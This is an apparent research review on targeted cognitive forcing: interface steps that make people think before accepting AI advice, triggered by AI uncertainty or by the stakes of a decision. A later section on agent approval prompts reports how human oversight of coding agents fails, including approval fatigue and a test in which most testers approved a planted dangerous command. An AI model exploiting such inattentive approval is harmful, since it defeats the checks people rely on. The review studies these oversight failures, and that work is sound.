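# Targeted cognitive forcing: making people think harder only about risky or uncertain AI outputs

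## Cognitive forcing and the proposal to use it selectively

Cognitive forcing is a step in an interface that makes a person think before they can accept AI advice. The person may have to give their own answer first, wait, or ask for the advice before it appears. Researchers in human-computer interaction study these steps because people often accept AI advice when it is wrong. But the steps take time and can irritate users, so some researchers have proposed using them only for a few carefully chosen decisions.

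Suppose a clinician is viewing a patient's record and an AI system has produced a diagnosis. With plain advice, the diagnosis appears beside the record and the clinician can accept it with a click. With uniform forcing, the software hides the diagnosis for every patient until the clinician has entered their own. With targeted forcing, most diagnoses appear immediately, and the clinician has to enter their own first only when a trigger fires. The trigger is the rule or signal that selects which decisions to force, such as low AI confidence or a condition that would be dangerous to miss.

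*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered clinical cases unaided and with a large language model, an AI system that generates text. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model, and helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when physicians had been right unaided and the model's advice was wrong, they resisted the advice only 64.6% of the time. A supporting citation cut that resistance from 92% to 35%, but it also raised the rate at which physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice, from 34% to 77%. A step that only made physicians more suspicious of all the model's advice would therefore lose much of the benefit.

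Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour and not a feeling. Trust influences it, but so does the wish to save time and reduce workload, so a clinician with modest trust in a system may still follow its advice at the end of a long shift.

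### Three ways to make someone think

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if people use them to spot bad reasoning, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom make that effort. They drew on dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly decide by quick heuristics and only occasionally by slow analysis. In their view, people form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow or ignore it accordingly, rather than weighing each explanation, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Later work gives this some support. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task.

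Clinical medicine already had a different kind of remedy. Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and the demand that a doctor explicitly rule out an alternative all interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision. Buçinca and colleagues turned the idea into three designs for AI advice:

- In the on-demand design, the advice stays hidden until the person clicks to see it. The researchers regarded this as a light form of forcing, on the theory that people attend more to what they have asked for.
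- In the decide-first design, which the paper calls "update", the person answers alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and explanation and may revise. A disagreement should make the person curious about the AI's reasons.
- In the wait design, a message that the AI is processing the image stays up for 30 seconds before the advice appears. The person has time to form a hypothesis and can then check the explanation against it.

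### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the designs with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 199 of them. Clinicians and judges are expensive to recruit, so the researchers chose a task that laypeople could do. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then picked a replacement that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. Someone guessing at random would pick the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

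The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient already low in them. Participants answered two blocks of 13 questions, each block under a different condition, and the AI was wrong on three questions per block. There were six conditions: the three forcing designs, one with no AI, and two with ordinary explained advice, one of which also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain.

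| Share of answers | No AI | Explained advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole answer right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing cut overreliance in the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. When the AI had missed the right ingredient, participants found it far more often with forcing than without, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. For the whole answer, including the replacement, overreliance fell only slightly, from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

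The researchers had predicted that forcing would improve accuracy over all the questions together, but they reported that the data did not support this. The figures in the table suggest that a loss elsewhere offset most of the benefit. If a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, an improvement from 8% to 27% on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by one. Accuracy on the questions where the AI was right must then have fallen, from roughly 72% to 67%. These are adjusted averages and the estimate is loose, but it fits the worry that forcing trades some overreliance for underreliance. No condition achieved complementarity, in which a person with AI advice is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The AI alone found the right ingredient 75% of the time.

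Participants who saw the AI's confidence did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only an explanation. This matters for targeting because it gives no sign that telling people the AI is unsure makes them think harder. However, each person saw only two conditions, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

### What people thought of it, and who gained

The paper's abstract states that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than explained advice (2.95 against 2.64), but not as making the task more difficult. Their average trust was lower (3.72 against 3.91), as was their wish to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The claimed trade-off rests mainly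 on correlations between lower trust and preference and better performance when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, so the results cannot show whether the more effective ones were less popular.

What people prefer and how well they perform can also differ outside AI advice. *When Friction Helps* (2026) compares versions of a blockchain game with and without a confirmation step for each transaction. Players strongly preferred the version without confirmations and believed they played better in it, but their measured move quality was lower (0.647 versus 0.698).

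Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps everyone equally. They used four questionnaire items to measure participants' Need for Cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in Need for Cognition. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant. Overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell significantly in the high group, from 77% to 57%, but the drop from 50% to 37% in the low group was not significant.

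The researchers concluded that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard (those high in Need for Cognition) and people who do not. That warning is fair, but the low group also gained. Its members found the right ingredient on 26% of the AI's errors with forcing and 9% without, nearly the same improvement as in the high group. Although the high group benefited more, its members trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less, while the low group's ratings barely changed.

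### The proposal

Buçinca and colleagues saw people's resistance to their designs as a serious limitation, because a tool that people resist using will not protect them for long. In their discussion section, they suggested that designers could build adaptive systems that use the most effective forcing steps "only in a small fraction of cases", where the step should substantially improve the final decision. The AI's uncertainty about a case and individual differences in the motivation to think should help to identify those cases. The researchers added that stricter steps might suit people low in Need for Cognition, who seemed to mind them less.

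Predicting when forcing will help is hard. The researchers note that such a system needs a model of how the human-AI team will perform on each case under each kind of intervention. Estimating whether the AI is wrong is only part of this. Suppose the AI in the clinic has low confidence in its reading of a rash. If the clinician would have caught the mistake anyway, forcing only adds delay. If the clinician has never seen such a rash, a forced first answer will be a guess, and the clinician may then accept the AI's suggestion by default. Forcing helps when the AI is wrong, the clinician would otherwise have accepted the error, and a moment's thought would lead to a better answer. The model also has to account for cases where thinking longer leads the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. All this is difficult to learn from data, because the same clinician cannot see the same case for the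 first time both with and without forcing.

The 2021 experiment did not test any of this. Participants in its forcing conditions went through the forcing step on every question, so the proposal began as a conjecture based on an average effect. The idea of stricter steps for people low in Need for Cognition has even less support, because the experiment could not distinguish the effects of strict designs from those of light ones.

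### Uniform friction with generative AI

Two studies from 2026 add evidence on the drawbacks of applying friction every time, this time with AI systems that write text. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that each imposed a different obstacle on every exchange. One required prompts of at least 20 words and capped its replies at about half the prompt's length. Another replied only with questions, and a third had users draft their own response before it gave one, similar to the decide-first design.

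All six obstructed chatbots raised workload and frustration, and all took longer to use than the ordinary chatbot, which averaged 3.15 minutes a task. The chatbot with the prompt minimum took roughly twice as long. Writing with any of the six took longer on average than writing with no AI, so the friction eliminated the time savings expected from the AI. But participants felt more ownership of what they wrote. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught the AI's errors, so their study provides evidence about the drawbacks of forcing but almost none about its main benefit.

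One participant met the word minimum by padding prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted the model's earlier text back in. Someone who already knew what they wanted to argue found the constant questioning obstructive, while others welcomed it because it helped them work out a position. Chen and Gero list fixed friction as a limitation of their prototypes and suggest letting users adjust it or turn it on when they want it.

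Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found smaller drawbacks and a less certain benefit. They gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, some had to reason about what would happen if a critical step failed, and some did both. A control group just clicked to proceed. Average cognitive load did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that forcing doesn't always feel like a burden.

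The researchers conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. It did significantly better than the what-if prompt, but not significantly better than no prompt. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but after adjustment for individual differences and for the task, its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. These results are too inconsistent to show that the prompt helps. Like Chen and Gero, Ghosh and colleagues suspect that treating everyone alike is a mistake, and they suggest fitting the prompt to the user's cognitive style. One of the 12 people they interviewed separately, who preferred to work without prompts, acknowledged that the assumptions prompt could be useful when uncertainty was higher.

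Ibrahim and colleagues likewise call for friction "at critical decision points", but proposals differ on how software should recognise such points. One view is that forcing should depend on the AI's uncertainty and the stakes of the decision. Another is that it should occur when the user's trust or behaviour suggests that they have stopped checking. A third is that the system should learn from data which kind of help to give and when, an approach that Buçinca and other colleagues took in 2024. Some researchers would rather withhold the advice or automate the decision than make people think harder. There is also a case for forcing thought on every decision, since a selective trigger can miss important errors.

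## When forcing some decisions can do as well as forcing all

Any realistic trigger will miss some of the AI's errors, so targeted forcing will be less accurate than uniform forcing if forcing never makes people reject good advice. But if it sometimes does, uniform forcing also causes some wrong decisions where the AI was right, and a good trigger avoids most of these.

### The rule for a single decision

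Suppose a clinician has to either refer a patient or send them home, and an AI system recommends one of the two. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right choice and rejecting right advice always leads to the wrong one. Five quantities then determine whether a forcing step is worthwhile:

- p is the chance that the AI is wrong about this case.
- a is the drop in overreliance that forcing causes. If clinicians accept 60% of wrong outputs without forcing and 40% with it, a is 20 percentage points, or 0.20.
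- b is the rise in underreliance that forcing causes. If clinicians reject 10% of right outputs without forcing and 15% with it, b is 5 points, or 0.05.
- L is the loss from a wrong decision, in money or any other unit.
- c is the cost of the extra effort and delay, in the same unit.

If the AI is wrong, forcing has a chance a of preventing the loss L, and if the AI is right, forcing has a chance b of causing it. The clinician pays c either way. Forcing is therefore worthwhile when

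p·a·L − (1 − p)·b·L − c > 0

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > b/(a + b) + c/(L·(a + b))

Higher stakes shrink the part of the threshold that comes from effort. But they can't push the threshold below b/(a + b), because a larger L makes a spoiled decision worse in the same proportion as it makes a prevented error more valuable. With a at 20 points and an effort cost of 1, the lowest chance of AI error that justifies forcing is:

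| Loss from a wrong decision | If b = 0 | If b = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 20.4% |

If forcing does no harm to correct decisions, it is justified in almost every case when the stakes are high enough. But when b is 5 points, the threshold never falls below 20%, however high the stakes.

That floor holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is often not the case in medicine. If the AI calls a mole harmless, wrongly accepting this could mean a missed cancer, while wrongly rejecting it means an unnecessary biopsy. If the missed cancer is ten times as bad, the floor falls from 20% to about 2.4%. This imbalance between the two mistakes, rather than high stakes in general, can justify forcing when the AI is probably right.

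The rule also requires forcing to have some effect. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. If a is zero, no value of p satisfies the rule, and even a perfect trigger would take up people's time without any benefit.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An AI makes 1,000 recommendations in a two-option task, and 200 are wrong. A trigger flags 300 cases, which contain 140 of the errors. Its recall, the share of wrong outputs that it catches, is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases in which the AI is wrong, is 140 out of 300, or 47%. Forcing reduces overreliance by 20 points wherever it applies, and the cost of effort is left out. The last two columns give the number of bad decisions averted, minus any that forcing causes:

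| Policy | Cases forced | AI errors among them | Net gain if b = 0 | Net gain if b = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform forcing | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
| Targeted forcing | 300 | 140 | 28 | 20 |
| Forcing at random | 300 | 60 | 12 | 0 |

When b is zero, targeted forcing improves accuracy less than uniform forcing does. It keeps 70% of the benefit, equal to the trigger's recall, with 30% of the interruptions. That might be worthwhile, but forcing every decision is better if only accuracy matters.

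When b is 5 points, uniform forcing still averts 40 bad decisions, but it also spoils 5% of the 800 decisions on which the AI was right, which is another 40. Targeted forcing averts 28 and spoils only 8, because just 160 of the flagged outputs were right. The AI is wrong in 8.6% of the 700 unflagged cases, well below the 20% floor, so forcing those would do more harm than good. In this example, targeted forcing becomes more accurate than uniform forcing once b exceeds only about 1.9 points.

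The invented effects are fairly close to those in the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. Those figures put the floor at about 21%, just below the AI's error rate of 25%, but they are too rough to show that a trigger would have done better.

If a designer loosens the trigger, the added cases have to meet the precision floor on their own, even if average precision stays above it. Suppose a looser trigger flags 200 more cases, of which 30 contain errors. Overall precision would still be 34%, well above the floor. But the AI is wrong in only 15% of the added cases, so forcing those decisions would avert 6 bad ones and cause 8.5.

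The example also assumes that forcing works equally well on flagged and unflagged cases. It may work less well on flagged cases, since an AI's hardest cases may be hard for people too. If forcing reduced overreliance by only 10 points on those cases, the net gain from targeting would fall from 20 to 6.

### What happens to the unforced cases

The arithmetic so far leaves out any effect that forcing some decisions may have on how people handle the rest. Users may start to treat the absence of a forcing step as a sign that the AI is right. With b at 5 points, the net gain of 20 disappears if acceptance of the 60 missed errors rises by 33 points, for example from 60% to 93%.

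Some extra acceptance is reasonable, though. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who works with an automated classifier. In the model, the person does best by demanding less evidence of a problem when the system gives an alert and more when it does not. In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 20% of all cases but only 8.6% of the unforced ones, so people should be more willing to accept its advice there.

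If acceptance also rises from 90% to just over 93% in the 640 unforced cases where the AI is right, people make 20 more good decisions, enough to cancel the loss from the missed errors. A study that reports only increased acceptance of missed errors therefore leaves out a possible benefit. But the gain offsets the loss only if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and a hospital might care far more about the missed errors. The case for forcing every decision depends largely on whether people do become less careful on unforced cases, which has to be tested.

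### What a fair test needs

Suppose researchers find that targeted forcing averts 12 bad decisions per 1,000 compared with plain advice. This would not show that the trigger works, because in the worked example with b at zero, forcing 300 cases at random averts just as many. A fair test therefore needs an arm in which the same number of cases are forced at random.

Imai and Li (2019) developed this comparison for uses such as personalised medicine in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*. Their measure, the population average prescriptive effect, is the average outcome under a targeting rule minus the average outcome when the same proportion of people are treated at random. To show why the proportion matters, they compare a rule that treats 80% of people with one that treats 20%. The first produces the better average outcome but does worse than treating 80% at random,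 while the second does better than treating 20% at random. In the worked example with b at zero, the trigger's prescriptive effect is 28 minus 12, or 16 decisions per 1,000.

The random arm shows whether the trigger selects useful cases, but a uniform arm is needed to test whether targeting keeps the benefit of forcing every decision. Imai and Li point out that if a treatment harms nobody and there is no budget limit, the best policy is to treat everyone. An arm with plain advice is also necessary, because targeted and uniform forcing could do equally well when neither helps.

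Researchers could run fewer arms by forcing cases at random in one experiment and then calculating how various triggers would have performed. But Imai and Li assume that treating one unit does not affect the outcome for another, which is false if being forced on one case changes how a clinician treats the next. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) describes a design that applies the rule during the experiment, by randomly assigning some units to the targeting rule and the rest to a random one. For cognitive forcing, the units should be people rather than decisions, with each person working under one policy throughout, so that the results would include any change in how people handle unforced cases.

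Such a test would have to be large. If people are right about 80% of the time, it would need nearly 10,000 decisions in each arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 decisions per 1,000 between targeted and random forcing. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the number needed would actually be higher. A small study that finds no difference between a trigger and random forcing would therefore provide little evidence about whether the trigger works.

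### The trigger as a signal detector

The threshold rule is a version of an older result from signal detection theory, which describes how to make yes-or-no decisions from ambiguous evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Lowering the cutoff for diagnosing glaucoma catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and no cutoff removes the overlap.

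For a trigger, the "disease" is a wrong AI output and the reading might be the AI's stated uncertainty. The best cutoff depends on how common errors are and on the value of each outcome. Swets and colleagues give a formula for it, which they credit to work by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Applied to forcing, where e is the AI's overall error rate, it becomes:

S = (1 − e)/e × (b·L + c)/(a·L − c)

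S is the earlier threshold expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be when the AI is wrong than when it is right. If we use the invented figures and ignore effort, S is 4 × 0.25, or 1. If the AI's error rate were 5% instead of 20%, S would be 4.75, so the trigger should require much stronger evidence.

Leaving the trigger unchanged when the AI improves can therefore do harm. In the example, the trigger flags 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones. If those rates hold while the AI's error rate falls to 5%, the trigger will catch 35 of 50 errors but also flag 190 right outputs. Its precision will drop from 47% to 16%, below the floor. Forcing those cases would prevent 7 bad decisions and cause 9.5.

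Signal detection theory can also describe the person who checks the AI's output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well people can detect errors, and response bias, which is how readily they report them. A forcing step that improves sensitivity can produce a large a with a small b. If the step only made people reject more advice, whether right or wrong, a and b would be about equal and the floor would be 50%, so the trigger in the example, with its precision of 47%, would do more harm than good.

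Overall accuracy can hide this difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require. In the worked example, when b is 5 points, uniform forcing improves 40 decisions and spoils 40 others, so accuracy is unchanged. Researchers should therefore report a and b separately. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept the AI's advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, which suggests that general suspicion is a poor goal.

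### Lessons from alarms that are often false

Alarm designers have long faced the problem of low precision when the events they want to detect are rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) showed in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate can be wrong most of the time it sounds, because collisions are rare. A trigger that flags a highly accurate AI's errors would have the same problem, since those errors are also rare.

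Giving such an alarm less attention may be a sensible response. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had participants respond to warnings while doing a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties for both. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and slowly when few were. Their strategies were close to optimal given the payoffs.

Users can't simply ignore a forcing step as they can an alarm. But they can still complete it without thinking, as one participant in Chen and Gero's study did by padding prompts with repeated letters. If users learn that the AI is usually right when the software forces them to answer first, they may enter the first plausible answer and move on. Low precision could then reduce a itself. In the worked example, where b is 5 points, targeting stops being useful if a falls from 20 points to below 6.

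The evidence for this "cry-wolf" effect is mixed. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while a display warned them of possible collisions. One version of the basic alert gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts, and another gave 16 false alarms and missed 4. Pilots complied less with the second version, but with it they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. The researchers concluded that extra false alarms can be justified because misses seemed harmful.

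Field evidence is mixed. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found that 47% of 497 alerts were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no less likely to do so, and they often acted before the alert sounded. They evidently had other ways of spotting a conflict, which someone checking an AI's answer may lack. Hospitals have had worse results. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, reports that 30 of 48 studies of alerts found negative effects and that some staff ignored or disabled alarms.

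There is a good argument for tolerating many false alarms when each one does little harm and a miss could be disastrous. Nesse (2018) calls this "the smoke detector principle" and uses it to explain why bodily defences such as pain and anxiety so often seem excessive. The principle fits forcing well when b is zero and the step takes a few seconds, but badly when forcing makes people abandon correct answers, because a false alarm then does harm that grows with the stakes.

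Chen and Gero suggested letting users adjust the friction themselves, but people are not very good at setting such thresholds. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students adjust an alarm for faulty products. Every group chose worse settings than the optimum. The students who came closest were shown how likely a fault was when the alarm sounded and when it stayed silent. For a forcing trigger, the equivalent figures are its precision and the AI's error rate in unforced cases, so anyone choosing a threshold should see both.

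## The view that forcing should follow the AI's uncertainty and the stakes

The chance that the AI is wrong and the loss from a wrong decision are the two quantities in the threshold rule that do not depend on the user. One view is that designers should build the trigger from these alone. Software can estimate both before anyone sees the advice, even for a new user, without tracking their behaviour or testing their personality. Developers can also measure such a trigger's recall and precision on old cases with known answers before recruiting participants.

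The approach works only if errors cluster where the AI is uncertain, and they largely do. *Transparent artificial intelligence-enabled interpretable and interactive sleep apnea assessment* examines a model that labels segments of a night's recording as normal or as a breathing event. The median gap between the model's probabilities for the two labels was above 0.9 when it was right and 0.276 in the 52 segments it got wrong.

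The pattern is weaker in language models. In tests reported in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the 20% of outputs with the lowest stated confidence contained 45% of all errors. Making people think harder about those outputs would cover more than twice as many errors as choosing a random 20%.

### Estimating uncertainty

A classifier assigns a probability to each option in a fixed list, and the simplest trigger for forcing is that no option is clearly more likely than the others. For instance, the system in *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* can flag cases with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for special attention.

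Other systems also measure how stable the prediction is. *CLIN-LLM* describes a diagnostic model that uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same case through the network several times with different parts randomly switched off. The software averages the results and calculates an uncertainty score. If the score exceeds a threshold that the developers set on validation data, the case goes to an expert. About 18% of test cases exceeded the threshold.

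Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these into a score for each word by averaging the log probabilities of its pieces:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is about 0.29. This is easy to calculate, but a model may give a word a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well.

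Repeated sampling avoids the problem of word choice. The software asks the model the same question several times and checks how often the answers agree. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combines this agreement with six other easily computed signals, such as answer length, to rank 100 outputs, of which 62 were right. The 50 most confident outputs included 47 right answers, so a trigger that fired on the other 50 would have caught 35 of the 38 errors, with a precision of 70%.

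The ranking was less orderly at the low-confidence end. Nine of the 25 least confident answers were right, compared with six of the 25 just above them. A stricter trigger that fired only on the bottom 25 would have caught 16 errors, and its precision would have fallen to 64%. With so few answers, this could be chance, and the paper calls for independent data because it used the same 100 labels to build and assess the ranking.

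Developers can also prompt the model to rate its own confidence, either by giving a percentage or by answering a follow-up question. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) uses a template from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, in which the model receives the question and its own proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true. The probability it assigns to "true" becomes the confidence score.

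### From a score to a forcing step

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a single score, and the developer chooses how often the set should contain the right one. Suppose a clinic wants the set to contain the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of patients. The developer takes 99 past cases with known diagnoses and calculates, for each, one minus the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis, so the value is high when that probability was low. The developer sorts the 99 values and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff, q. In general, for n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the kth smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

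For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose probability is at least 1 − q. Suppose q is 0.72, so a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.28. A patient has a rash, and the AI gives eczema 62%, psoriasis 30% and ringworm 8%. The set contains eczema and psoriasis. Because there is more than one diagnosis in the set, the trigger fires, and the clinician has to enter their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. For the next patient, the AI gives eczema 93%. Only eczema qualifies, so the software shows the advice immediately.

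The size of the set is a convenient trigger for forcing, but the threshold rule depends on the chance that the AI is wrong. The developer can estimate that chance from past cases in which the AI gave its top diagnosis a probability of about 62%. If the AI was wrong in 35% of those cases, the chance of error is well above the 20% threshold in the earlier example, and forcing is justified. If it was wrong in only 10%, the 62% figure is too low, and forcing would do more harm than good.

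A 90% guarantee is also an average over all patients, so the error rate in the unforced cases can be higher than 10%. If 60% of patients get a set with a single diagnosis and all the misses fall among them, the AI could be wrong in about 17% of the cases where the clinician sees its advice without interruption. The guarantee also holds only if new patients resemble the past ones.

Researchers already use conformal methods in several settings. Moghaddam and Alipour's (2026) review of 50 works, *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, cites one in which conformal sets improved human decisions and another that used them to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* uses the method to mark the uncertain parts of an organ's outline in a medical image. Nobody has yet validated this use in clinical practice.

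### Triggers based on stakes

A stakes trigger depends mainly on how severe the damage from a wrong decision would be and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the scale to grade past sessions, but a designer could attach forcing steps to such grades. For example, advice on decisions below 4 might appear at once, while advice on anything above 7 might appear only after a delay and after the person has given their own answer.

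*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who rely on chatbots make independent checks in proportion to the stakes and wait a minimum time before high-stakes decisions. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not test these rules. It also presents them as habits for users to adopt, whereas a forcing trigger would build them into the software.

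Some evidence supports having software apply the rule. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the stakes and whether people had AI advice. Higher stakes did not significantly change the effect of the advice on people's willingness to withhold judgement. If that result holds more widely, people who know that a decision is important will not necessarily be more careful with the AI's answer.

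Rating the stakes can be difficult because the same action may be harmless or disastrous depending on where it happens. A programmer's agent might upload code to the company's private store or to a public website with nearly the same command. Anthropic had to give its software information about the destination to tell these apart. A trigger that rates only the type of action would either interrupt every upload or miss the ones that leak code.

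### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software, are the most widely deployed example of stakes triggers. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to ask the user before completing actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked before 91% of relevant actions in testing, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and every financial transaction. On sensitive sites such as email or banking, a "Watch Mode" also pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

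These figures measure how reliably the agent recognises a risky action, not how many wrong outputs the trigger catches or whether users noticed mistakes once the agent had asked.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a boundary instead. It works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and under the "on-request" setting it asks permission when it needs to go outside. Under a stricter setting, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under another it never asks. Developers who build their own agents can rate the risk of each tool. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice, describes ratings of low, medium or high based on reversibility, access and financial impact, with a pause before high-risk steps such as a large refund.

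However, making people pause does not guarantee that they will think. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of these prompts, but most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness.

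Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and in each session it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make an automated alternative the default. But even if people refused three times as often when working on their own code, most would still have approved the command.

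Someone can click "approve" without forming any view of the command, because the click is the same whatever the command does. A decide-first step at least requires an answer about the case. Ghosh and colleagues did not count a click to proceed as forcing. However, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They might read plans more carefully than single commands, but plans may also need changing more often.

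The Claude Code prompts were also poorly targeted. They covered so many routine commands that their precision must have been very low, which may partly explain the poor results. Those results do not show that people would click through a prompt that appeared twice a week and was usually warranted.

### What people do when they see the uncertainty

Most recent user studies of AI uncertainty show it to users rather than use it to trigger a forcing step. Earlier work often attached a single statement of doubt to the whole answer. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Newer interfaces can mark the specific words or claims in doubt, which seems closer to what targeted forcing needs.

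Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether this extra detail helps. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. A control group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

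None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was highest in the control group at 65.7%. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong:

| Share of answers | No uncertainty shown | Uncertain words highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |

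The highlighting seems to have made people more willing to accept the whole answer, although it was meant to direct doubt to the weak parts. Perhaps the many unhighlighted words looked reassuring. People who saw scores for each reasoning step followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and also searched the web less often. Seeing the AI's own account of its uncertainty may have felt like a substitute for checking.

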